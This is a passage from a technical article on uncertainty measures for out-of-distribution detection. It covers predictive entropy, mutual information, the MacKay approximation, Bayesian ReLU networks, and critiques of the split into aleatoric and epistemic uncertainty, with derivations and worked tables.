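The average of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ over Gaussian logits has an exact solution. $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that an independent standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $\lambda a$, or equivalently that $Z/\lambda-a\leq 0$. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-m$ and variance $8/\pi+v$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\lambda a)] = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{8/\pi+v}}\right).$$

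Replacing $\Phi$ with the sigmoid again gives the usual form:

$$\bar p \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The last replacement isn't necessary, since computers can evaluate $\Phi$ easily. But Mucsányi and colleagues report that it improves the approximation overall, possibly because the sigmoid has thicker tails.

The formula shows directly how logit variance affects predictive entropy. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, use it to score individual pixels in an image-segmentation model, and they prove that the entropy never falls as $v$ increases with $m$ held fixed. Write $a=|m|/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ for the effective logit. It shrinks as $v$ grows, unless $m$ is zero. The entropy of $\sigma(a)$, measured with natural logarithms, has derivative

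$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big),$$

which is negative for positive $a$. A larger variance means a smaller effective logit, and a smaller effective logit means a higher entropy. If $m$ is zero, the entropy is already 1 bit and the variance has no effect.

The result doesn't depend on the approximation. For Gaussian logits with a positive mean, the exact average also falls towards 0.5 as the variance grows. This happens because the sigmoid curves downwards for positive logits and upwards by the same amount for negative ones, and the Gaussian puts more weight on the positive side.

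### Why this is still not accumulation

Predictive entropy can rise with each new source of uncertainty, but by less each time. Suppose an input has a mean logit of 2 and ten unfamiliar directions, each of which adds 4 to the logit variance. Under the MacKay approximation, predictive entropy starts at 0.53 bits. The first direction raises it by 0.24 bits, but the tenth raises it by only 0.004. In regression, each direction would add the same amount to the predictive variance.

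The lemma's condition that the mean stays fixed is a greater problem, because inputs far from the training data often also have larger mean logits. This happens in Bayesian logistic regression, which passes the same weighted sum of features as Bayesian linear regression through a sigmoid. Along one direction, an input at distance $\delta$ from the decision boundary has logit $\delta s$, where the slope $s$ varies between models and is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1.

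The mean logit is $2\delta$, and the logit variance is $\delta^2$. The variance grows quadratically, as *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* guarantees for distance-preserving features. The classifier's scores, computed here by numerical integration, do not grow as fast as the variance.

| Distance $\delta$ | Logit variance | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
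|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.623 | 0.545 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.932 | 0.357 | 0.242 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.970 | 0.195 | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.975 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.139 |
| Limit | unbounded | 0.977 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.157 |

As $\delta$ grows, a model's predicted probability of class 1 tends to 1 if its slope is positive and to 0 if its slope is negative. The averaged probability therefore tends to the share of models with a positive slope, which is $\Phi(2)=0.977$, and the entropy of the averaged prediction tends to about 0.16 bits. Each model's own entropy tends to zero, so expected entropy does too, and mutual information tends to the same 0.16 bits.

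Predictive entropy therefore ranks these inputs in the wrong order. If the ID inputs lay within a distance of 2 from the boundary and the OOD inputs lay farther away, every OOD input would have a lower score than every ID input, and AUROC would be 0. Mutual information rises throughout the table and would rank them correctly, but a hundredfold increase in logit variance, from 1 to 100, adds only 0.06 bits.

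Mutual information can also be misleading when comparing inputs that lie in different directions. Suppose that along another direction the slope has mean 0 and variance 1, so half the models favour each class. At a distance of 2, mutual information is 0.33 bits, about twice what it can reach at any distance along the first direction. Predictive entropy is 1 bit there, compared with 0.17 bits at a distance of 10 along the first. Both scores depend mainly on whether the models favour the same class, and much less on how far the input is from the training data.

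For the first direction, the effective logit in the MacKay approximation tends to $2/\sqrt{\pi/8}=3.19$ and the averaged probability to 0.96, so predictive entropy tends to 0.24 bits instead of the correct 0.16. All of this error comes from the last step, which replaces $\Phi$ with the sigmoid. Before that step, the formula tends to $\Phi(2)$, which is exact.

### Partial remedies from a wider posterior

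Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, present the same kind of limit as good news. A ReLU network uses hidden units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single fixed setting of the weights, its confidence tends to 1 along almost every direction away from the origin, so its entropy tends to zero. For two-class networks, Kristiadi and colleagues prove under the MacKay approximation that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the limit below 1. Making only the last layer Bayesian is enough. If its weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the far-away confidence is at most

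$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. A mean of 2 and a variance of 1 give the same 0.96 as before.

A confidence of 0.96 is still high for an input far from any training data. With a Laplace approximation, widening the prior lowers it further, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also makes the network less confident on ID inputs. A detector needs the difference between ID and OOD scores to grow, so lowering confidence everywhere may not help.

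In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers traced the remaining overconfidence to how fast the logit's mean and variance grow with distance. The mean grows linearly and the variance quadratically, so the standard deviation also grows linearly and its ratio to the mean approaches a constant. Their remedy adds a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The process represents infinitely many extra ReLU features, placed further and further out, and leaves the mean logit unchanged.

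In the logistic example, a variance of $\delta^3$ would lower the averaged probability at $\delta=10$ from 0.975 to about 0.74, raising predictive entropy from 0.17 to 0.83 bits. As $\delta$ grows further, the averaged probability would approach 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes, showing that the prediction becomes uniform far from the data. Predictive entropy then rises far from the data, as it should, but it still has a maximum, so very distant inputs score about the same as ambiguous familiar ones.

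### The limit for ensembles of ReLU networks

The logistic example has one direction and Gaussian slopes. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove a more general result for ReLU classifiers. They multiply one input coordinate by an ever larger number, keep the others fixed, and examine how the uncertainty scores change.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region the same hidden units are active, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. As the chosen coordinate grows, the input eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. This is because the input moves along a straight line, so it cannot return to a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions to enter.

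In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate, given by an entry of $V$. Ulmer and Cinà assume that $V$ has no zero entries, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. The softmax then saturates, and the prediction approaches a limit. For several networks, they make the same assumption about each one's final region. They then prove that predictive entropy, mutual information, the largest averaged probability and the average variance of the class probabilities all converge to fixed values.

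The theorem doesn't specify those values, but another result in the paper makes them easy to find in the usual case, where no two classes' logits grow at exactly the same rate. The class whose logit grows fastest then ends up with all of a network's probability, and the averaged prediction is the share of networks that predict each class. Expected entropy is zero, so predictive entropy and mutual information both equal the entropy of these shares. For an ensemble of five, a 3–2 split gives 0.97 bits and a 4–1 split gives 0.72. If all the networks predict the same class, both scores are zero, the lowest possible value, no matter how far away the input is.

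Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs. This conclusion goes beyond convergence, which does little harm in a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. The classifier's limit is a problem because it depends on the vote and can fall anywhere on the scale, including below the scores of familiar inputs. A diverse ensemble may therefore still give some distant inputs high scores.

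Their experiments on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents are consistent with this. A single network, a dropout network and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of nearly constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble trained for diversity among its members. The scores also kept changing near decision boundaries, where the theorem's assumption can fail. In one plot, about 6.3% of the points lay in a region where $V$ had a zero entry.

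The theorem applies most naturally to measurements with no fixed upper limit, such as some of the hospital data that motivated the work. Pixel values are bounded, so we can't move a photograph indefinitely along one coordinate, and the theorem alone cannot establish how the scores behave on near OOD images. The theorem also doesn't cover categorical features, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

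### In defence of the averaged prediction

For predicting a single label, ignoring dispersion is correct. Suppose a forecaster must report class probabilities $q$ and pays a penalty of $-\log_2 q_k$ if the label turns out to be $k$. The forecaster doesn't know which of the $M$ models is right and gives them equal weight. The expected penalty is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{mk}\log_2 q_k\right) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log_2 q_k.$$

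The expected logarithmic penalty depends on the individual models' probabilities only through their average, $\bar p$. It is smallest when $q=\bar p$, where it equals $H(\bar p)$. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) generalizes this idea by defining uncertainty as the loss that someone expects after choosing the best action given their beliefs. Under this definition, the logarithmic penalty leads to entropy and squared error leads to variance.

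The same cancellation occurs for any loss that depends on one action and one label. Someone offered an even-money bet on "cat" should value it equally under all three ensembles, because the chance of winning is one half in each. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) argues on related grounds that a prediction should be a distribution over labels, not a distribution over such distributions. Wimmer and colleagues concede that the uncertainty about the label is arguably the same for their uniform and two-point examples.

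The argument no longer holds when a decision depends on several labels that share an unknown. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls a prediction for one label a marginal prediction and a prediction for several labels together a joint prediction. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates the difference with two coins whose predictions are both 50:50 for one flip but differ for a sequence of flips.

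The three ensembles differ in the same way. Suppose two nearly identical animals appear, so the same model is right about both. If both models give each class a probability of 0.5, the four possible pairs of labels are equally likely. If the models are certain of opposite classes, both animals are cats or both are dogs, and seeing one label reveals the other. The entropy of the pair is 2 bits for the first ensemble, 1.68 for the one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 for the one whose models are certain. Joint predictions distinguish the ensembles, but joint entropy falls as the models disagree more, so replacing predictive entropy with it would not give a score that accumulates uncertainty.

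*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that predictions with the best possible marginal log loss can lead to decisions no better than random guesses when the reward depends on several labels. In the experiments in *The Neural Testbed*, most Bayesian deep learning methods did not significantly outperform a single ordinary network on marginal predictions after tuning, but the methods differed clearly on joint predictions for ten inputs. A test that scores one label at a time can therefore miss much of what a set of models adds. *Probabilistic supervised learning* also rejects joint predictions, but its argument is strongest for tasks that score each label separately.

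OOD detection differs even more from predicting a single label, because the forecaster's penalty assumes that one of the listed classes is correct. A fox is neither a cat nor a dog, so the expected penalty for predicting its label is of little help in deciding whether the classifier should have accepted the picture. Disagreement between the models may still be useful evidence for that decision, even when it doesn't change the expected penalty for predicting "cat".

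One response is to measure uncertainty without using the averaged prediction. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) keeps expected entropy as the aleatoric part but measures epistemic uncertainty as the expected divergence between the predictions of two models drawn independently. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this divergence is 1.27 bits. Adding the expected entropy of 0.47 bits gives a total of 1.74 bits, above the 1-bit ceiling. If two models assign probability 1 to opposite classes, the expected divergence is infinite.

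## Derivation: why mutual information can fall as total doubt rises

Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so it falls from one input to another whenever expected entropy rises more than predictive entropy. This can happen on the inputs that a detector should flag, if every model is unsure about them in much the same way.

### Unsure models leave little room for disagreement

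With $K$ classes, predictive entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, so

$$\text{mutual information} \leq \log_2 K - \text{expected entropy}.$$

With ten classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which it reaches when that prediction is uniform. If the models' own predictions have an average entropy of 3 bits, mutual information therefore cannot exceed 0.32 bits, however the models disagree. A familiar image has a mutual information of 0.72 bits if four of five networks are certain of one class and the fifth is certain of another.

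Even with only two classes and two models, mutual information can rank an OOD input as less uncertain than an ID input. This happens, for example, when the models give class 1 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the OOD input, and 0.95 and 0.6 on the ID input.

| Input | Probabilities for class 1 | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
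| OOD | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ID | 0.95 and 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| ID, half the labels random | 0.725 and 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The OOD input has 0.23 bits more predictive entropy than the ID input but 0.34 bits more expected entropy, so its mutual information is 0.11 bits lower. Mutual information therefore ranks the OOD input below the ID input, even though predictive entropy ranks it higher. Xia and Bouganis observed this effect on real images.

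The models disagree less about the OOD input than about the ID input, as the lower mutual information correctly indicates. Their probabilities differ by 0.2 on the OOD input and 0.35 on the ID input, and their logits differ by 0.8 and 2.5. The OOD input is distinctive because neither model is confident about it, and mutual information subtracts that part of the doubt. The same subtraction helps on familiar but ambiguous images, such as Smith and Gal's blended digits, so neither score is better for every mix of inputs.

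The last row of the table shows one input's mutual information falling as its total doubt rises. Suppose random classes replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, and each model's prediction changes accordingly from $p_m$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p_m + \varepsilon u$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. Mixing in the uniform distribution raises predictive entropy unless the averaged prediction was already uniform. It also multiplies mutual information by at most $1-\varepsilon$, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex. With half the labels random, predictive entropy rises from 0.77 to 0.94 bits, while mutual information falls from 0.14 to 0.02 bits.

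In regression, extra label noise lowers mutual information even though it leaves the variance of the models' means unchanged, as in the straight-line example with noisier labels at $x=10$. The ceiling of $\log_2 K$ is therefore not the only cause of the fall. Mutual information measures how much observing a label would reduce uncertainty about which model is right, and a noisier label reduces it less.

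### Estimating disagreement from a few models

With five models and ten classes, $\log_2 M$ bits is the tighter limit on mutual information until expected entropy passes 1 bit. Beyond that point, the limit depends on how uncertain the individual models are. With two classes, the number of models never affects the limit, since even two models can reach the maximum of 1 bit.

A small sample also causes estimation errors well below the ceiling. Suppose 95% of the models in a posterior are certain of class 1 and the other 5% are certain of class 2. Mutual information over the whole posterior is 0.29 bits. Five models drawn at random all agree 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. They split 4–1 about 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits. The average estimate is 0.17 bits, and no individual estimate is close to the true value.

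Estimates of predictive entropy from a small sample of models are too low on average because entropy is concave, so the average of a few predictions tends to have less entropy than the average over the whole posterior. Estimates of expected entropy aren't biased this way. Predictive entropy and mutual information are therefore underestimated by the same number of bits on average, which is a larger share of mutual information because it is the smaller quantity. When the models' probabilities are close together, five models underestimate mutual information by about a fifth. A constant shortfall of a fifth wouldn't change how inputs rank, but the estimates also vary randomly from input to input, depending on whether the sample includes a model whose prediction differs from the others, and this variation can change the ranking.

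Wimmer and colleagues expect ensembles of five to ten members to systematically miss less probable predictions, which would affect epistemic uncertainty most. In their experiments, however, the qualitative behaviour of the uncertainty measures changed little with ensemble size.

### Four further objections

Wimmer and colleagues address predictive entropy in Proposition 1. In Propositions 2, 3 and 4, they set out requirements for a measure of epistemic uncertainty and state that mutual information violates each one. Proposition 5 concerns the additive split. Their examples use second-order distributions over the probability of class 1.

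| Second-order distribution | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |

Proposition 2 concerns complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty, like total uncertainty, to be greatest for the uniform distribution. For that distribution, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as label noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the two-point distribution, which they regard as representing more knowledge.

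Proposition 3 concerns a distribution that moves without changing its width. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the learner then knows just as much as before, so epistemic uncertainty should stay the same. In their example, a uniform distribution moves from the interval 0.3 to 0.7 to the interval 0.45 to 0.85, and they report that mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. The second figure is too high. Integrating the entropy over each interval gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives matching values of 0.027 and 0.030 nats. Proposition 3 still holds, but its example shows a difference of about 11% rather than the reported factor of two.

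Proposition 4, that mutual information violates the requirement to rise under a mean-preserving spread, is false. Such a spread leaves predictive entropy unchanged but lowers expected entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so it must rise.

The example given for Proposition 4 starts with half the weight on 0.45 and half on 0.95, which has a mean of 0.7, and ends with the uniform distribution, which has a mean of 0.5. Because the mean changes, the example isn't a mean-preserving spread. Mutual information also rises in it, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, as Wimmer and colleagues say it should when more hypotheses become plausible.

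Later papers disagree about this point. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, state in a theorem that entropy-based measures computed one class at a time satisfy the strict requirement. With two classes, their epistemic measure is twice the mutual information, so the theorem contradicts Proposition 4. Wimmer co-wrote both this paper and the one containing Proposition 4. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, nevertheless repeat Proposition 4 as an established result. The correction matters for OOD detection because it shows that mutual information, unlike predictive entropy, depends on how widely the probabilities spread around a fixed mean.

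Proposition 5 concerns the assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic uncertainty and label noise. Wimmer and colleagues argue that before a learner has seen any data, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale with the same maximum, they are then equal, and the sum leaves zero for label noise. But the learner has no grounds for ruling out noisy labels. Wimmer and colleagues therefore conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on the true label noise. Keeping the additive split would require giving up another assumption, such as the shared scale.

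The entropy identity avoids this contradiction only because it violates the requirement in Proposition 2, giving the uniform distribution 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty instead of the required 1 bit. Proposition 5 therefore shows that a set of requirements is incompatible with addition, not that the identity is inconsistent. The argument doesn't apply to predictive variance in regression because that variance has no maximum.

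### Mutual information as expected learning

Mutual information correctly measures how much we would learn about the model from a label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues wanted from it. Under the two-point distribution, a single label reveals which model is right, so it provides 1 bit of information. Under the uniform distribution, a label of class 1 makes high probabilities more plausible than low ones but rules out almost nothing. It changes a flat density into one proportional to $p$, and the divergence between the two is 0.28 bits. Wimmer and colleagues accept these numbers as mathematically correct. They object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, while people usually understand epistemic uncertainty as ignorance.

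The distinction becomes clearer with more than one label. Suppose $n$ people label the same input independently. Under the uniform distribution, every count of class 1 labels from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the mutual information between the model and all $n$ labels is

$$\log_2(n+1) + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\log_2\binom{n}{k} - \frac{n}{2\ln 2}.$$

The first two terms give the entropy of the sequence of labels, and the last is $n$ times the expected entropy of 0.72 bits.

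| Number of labels | Uniform distribution (bits) | Two-point distribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 1 |

From seven labels on, the uniform distribution has the higher value, which grows without limit. Someone who starts from the uniform distribution has more to learn in total but learns it more slowly. The standard score covers only one label, so it measures how much one would learn from the next label, not how much remains to be learned. That is the right quantity for choosing which input to label next, but an OOD detector usually receives no label, so this justification from active learning doesn't automatically apply.

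Sale, Hofman and colleagues offer a different defence, based on prediction loss, that also answers Proposition 5. They define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve without knowing the right model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the forecaster knew that model, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With a logarithmic loss, these are the three standard entropy measures. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty sum to the total because learning the right model removes part of the expected loss and leaves the rest. This justifies the addition without assuming that an ignorant forecaster faces no label noise.

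The loss-based argument relies on the average prediction being the best forecast. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* objects that comparing each model with the average treats the average as the true model's prediction. In the two-point case, the average is 0.5, which no plausible model predicts. This objection motivates the pairwise replacement described earlier, but it doesn't change how mutual information relates to learning or logarithmic loss.

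### Which requirements can a defender reject?

The requirement that epistemic uncertainty be greatest for the uniform distribution is the easiest to reject. Like the same requirement for total uncertainty, it conflicts with the strict requirement on mean-preserving spreads, which implies that the two-point distribution must rank above the uniform one. Mutual information ranks the two distributions in that order.

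Several of the critics have changed their position on this requirement. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) requires only total uncertainty to be greatest under the uniform distribution. When there is no label noise, it requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest for an even mixture of fully certain predictions, a condition that mutual information meets. The 2024 paper on label-wise measures returns to the original requirement but calls it controversial, particularly in statistics and decision theory. Its preferred epistemic measure, the variance of the probabilities, also fails the original requirement, because the variance is 0.083 for the uniform distribution and 0.25 for the two-point one.

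Rejecting the location requirement means explaining why the same spread should count differently in different places. For probabilities that lie close together around a mean $\mu$, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the approximation

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\mu(1-\mu)},$$

measured with natural logarithms. The denominator is largest at $\mu=0.5$, so a given spread of probabilities counts least there. The same paper proves that disagreement stays constant under every shift only if the underlying loss is quadratic, as squared error is. In its view, the location requirement is therefore a choice of loss and not a condition that every measure of uncertainty must meet.

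Toure and Stephens go further and argue that violating the location requirement is useful. The variance of a probability cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so for a rare class it is small even if the models disagree strongly in relative terms. Suppose one model gives a patient a 1% chance of a rare disease and another gives 5%. Mutual information is 0.011 bits, about nine times what it is for probabilities of 48% and 52%, although both pairs are four percentage points apart. A doctor would probably care more about the disagreement between 1% and 5%.

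For OOD detection, this might seem to put every input with flat predictions at a disadvantage. Whether it does depends on how the models disagree. The slope of the sigmoid at probability $\mu$ is $\mu(1-\mu)$, so a small logit variance $v$ produces a probability variance of about $\mu^2(1-\mu)^2v$. Substituting this into the approximation gives

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\mu(1-\mu)\,v}{2},$$

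which is largest at $\mu=0.5$. The same small spread of logits therefore counts about five times as much at a mean probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. Flat predictions alone don't reverse a ranking. In the opening example, the logits were also much closer together on the OOD input than on the ID input.

Given these replies, mutual information is still a reasonable measure of disagreement. It responds to every mean-preserving spread, and its dependence on location follows from the logarithmic loss. But it does not measure accumulated uncertainty, because label noise lowers it.

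### Does epistemic mean reducible?

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition is incompatible with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an example with an unknown bit $J$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two kinds of input. Every training input is of kind 0, where the label is a fair coin toss independent of $J$. For inputs of kind 1, the label is always $J$.

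For an input of kind 1, predictive entropy is 1 bit. Knowing $J$ would settle the label, so expected entropy is zero and mutual information is also 1 bit. More training data can't reduce this uncertainty, because the training inputs are all of kind 0 and carry no information about $J$, but a single label from an input of kind 1 would remove it. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic as measured by mutual information, but none of it is epistemic under the definition if "more data" means more training examples.

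Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: label noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. If a few training examples come from the unfamiliar region, the uncertainty eventually disappears, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose the label at kind 1 matches $J$ only 90% of the time, so mutual information starts at 0.53 bits. If one training example in a million is of kind 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of those 0.53 bits remains after 780,000 training examples.

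More data can even raise mutual information. If a label and $J$ are independent fair random bits, their mutual information is zero. Once we learn only whether they are equal, each determines the other, and their mutual information becomes 1 bit.

A defender can answer that what counts as "reducible" always depended on what one is allowed to change. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* attributes this reply to a 2026 paper by Sale, Kotelevskii and others, who keep the two categories but let the same uncertainty move between them when the modelling set-up changes. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining the model. Young replies that this gives up the definition people use in practice, for instance when they test an epistemic measure by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows.

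*Subjective Risk Decomposition* accepts the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" if one names the resource that would reduce the uncertainty, but avoids calling mutual information "epistemic" because its formula doesn't involve learning. In one experiment, a logistic regression with a straight decision boundary was trained on data whose true boundary was curved. Its predictions remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data was used. A wide enough neural network removed this excess uncertainty, which would usually be interpreted as label noise. The network was overconfident when trained on few examples, so more data made its predictions more uncertain while bringing them closer to the truth.

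Both sides accept that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the available data and models. For OOD detection, Young's example favours mutual information in principle. A million more pictures of cats and dogs need not teach a classifier anything about foxes, so a detector's score for a fox should stay high as the training set grows. Exact mutual information stays high in Young's example because nothing learned from familiar inputs applies to unfamiliar ones. The straight-line regression was built on the opposite assumption, so its uncertainty at $x=10$ almost vanished with enough data.

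An ensemble's mutual information may differ from the exact value. Young considers networks trained across many datasets until each one outputs the correct Bayesian average. In the two-region example, every network would then predict 0.5 for an input of kind 1. The ensemble's predictive entropy would correctly be 1 bit, but its expected entropy would also be 1 bit, so its mutual information would be zero. In Young's experiments, ensemble disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same.

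Young shows that when networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement comes from their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data stay the same.

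## Controlled experiments: is the measure or the model at fault?

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input because its score is badly suited to the task, or because its models' predictions agree when they should differ. One way to separate these causes is to check whether the detector would still miss the input with an exact posterior. A simple learner that counts labels has an exact posterior, unlike deep ensembles and Laplace approximations.

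Suppose this learner starts from a uniform distribution over the probability of class 1 at each input and applies Bayes' rule as labels arrive. After $a$ labels of class 1 and $b$ of class 0, with $n=a+b$, its averaged prediction for class 1 is $(a+1)/(n+2)$. Its expected entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is

$$h(n+2) - \frac{a+1}{n+2}\,h(a+1) - \frac{b+1}{n+2}\,h(b+1), \qquad h(k)=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k.$$

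The table gives the results in bits. In the last row, coin tosses replace half the labels and the learner knows this, so its distribution is uniform between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Input | Labels seen | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ambiguous | 50 of each class | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Familiar, few labels | 2 of class 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
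| Unfamiliar | none | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Unfamiliar, half the labels random | none | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the ambiguous familiar input as for both unfamiliar ones. Mutual information separates them, but it ranks the unfamiliar input with noisy labels below the familiar input with two labels. Since the posterior is exact, the measures cause both errors. The example can't show how common such errors are, because this learner treats every input separately, while a network generalises from one input to another.

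### The same formula with different models

Wimmer and colleagues compared deep ensembles of ten networks with Laplace approximations, drawing ten networks from each approximation. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the much larger EfficientNet-B7 for CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes. They rescaled the entropy measures to range from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the test images and three runs.

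In one experiment they varied only the share of the training data that the networks received.

| Models and data | Share of training data | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ensemble, MNIST | 1% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
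| Laplace, MNIST | 1% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Wimmer and colleagues predicted that mutual information would start high and fall as training data was added, while expected entropy would rise towards the true label noise. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's expected entropy instead fell from 0.71 to 0.05. Its mutual information rose when the share of training data increased from 1% to 2%, then began to fall. They judged the starting values of mutual information too low for networks trained on so little data.

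The measure explains at least part of this. Wimmer and colleagues regard a uniform distribution over all ten-class probability vectors as complete ignorance. Its expected entropy is $\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10}=1.93$ with natural logarithms, or 0.84 of the maximum, which leaves 0.16 for mutual information. The ensemble's 0.23 is already higher than that, and an exact posterior would not necessarily give more.

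On MNIST, the models matter far more. The ensemble and the Laplace approximation used the same kind of network and the same amount of data, yet their mutual information differed by a factor of about 40. Each Laplace network gave almost all its probability to one class, but the ten networks disagreed on which class. Wimmer and colleagues found the Laplace result closest to what they expected. But a Gaussian that is too wide would also cause such disagreement, and with all the training data the Laplace predictive entropy was still 0.09, about 13 times the ensemble's. At least one of the two sets of models must be far from the exact posterior, but the experiment doesn't show which.

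Sampling adds a separate error. When Wimmer and colleagues recomputed the scores using only five of the ten Laplace networks at a time, mutual information fell from 0.77 to 0.58, while expected entropy stayed at 0.01. With five networks, mutual information cannot exceed 0.70 on this scale. Both calculations used the same approximate posterior and formula, so the fall came entirely from using fewer samples.

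### Noisy images and unfamiliar shapes

A second experiment made the images less informative by shrinking them. At 10% of the original resolution, a digit has only 3 × 3 pixels. Between 10% and 5% resolution, the MNIST ensemble's predictive entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.77, while its mutual information fell from 0.012 to 0.006. Mutual information can therefore fall while predictive entropy rises on real images too. It fell because the networks' predictions became more alike, not because of the entropy ceiling, since an expected entropy of 0.76 leaves room for a mutual information of up to 0.24.

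Wimmer and colleagues consider this agreement questionable because noisier data should make the boundaries between classes harder to learn, but it may be correct. The networks had tens of thousands of tiny images to learn from, so they could have learned quite accurately how ambiguous each one is. Networks sampled from an exact posterior would then agree too. The Laplace approximation again gave a very different result at 5% resolution, where mutual information made up 56% of its predictive entropy, compared with less than 1% for the ensemble.

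They found a similar dependence on the model with a synthetic dataset of two features and four classes. As they moved the classes closer together, both expected entropy and mutual information rose for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For an ensemble of small neural networks, mutual information barely rose. Letting the forest's trees grow deeper also lowered its expected entropy considerably, although the data were just as noisy and accuracy changed little. Expected entropy therefore depends partly on the chosen model, even though people use it to measure label noise.

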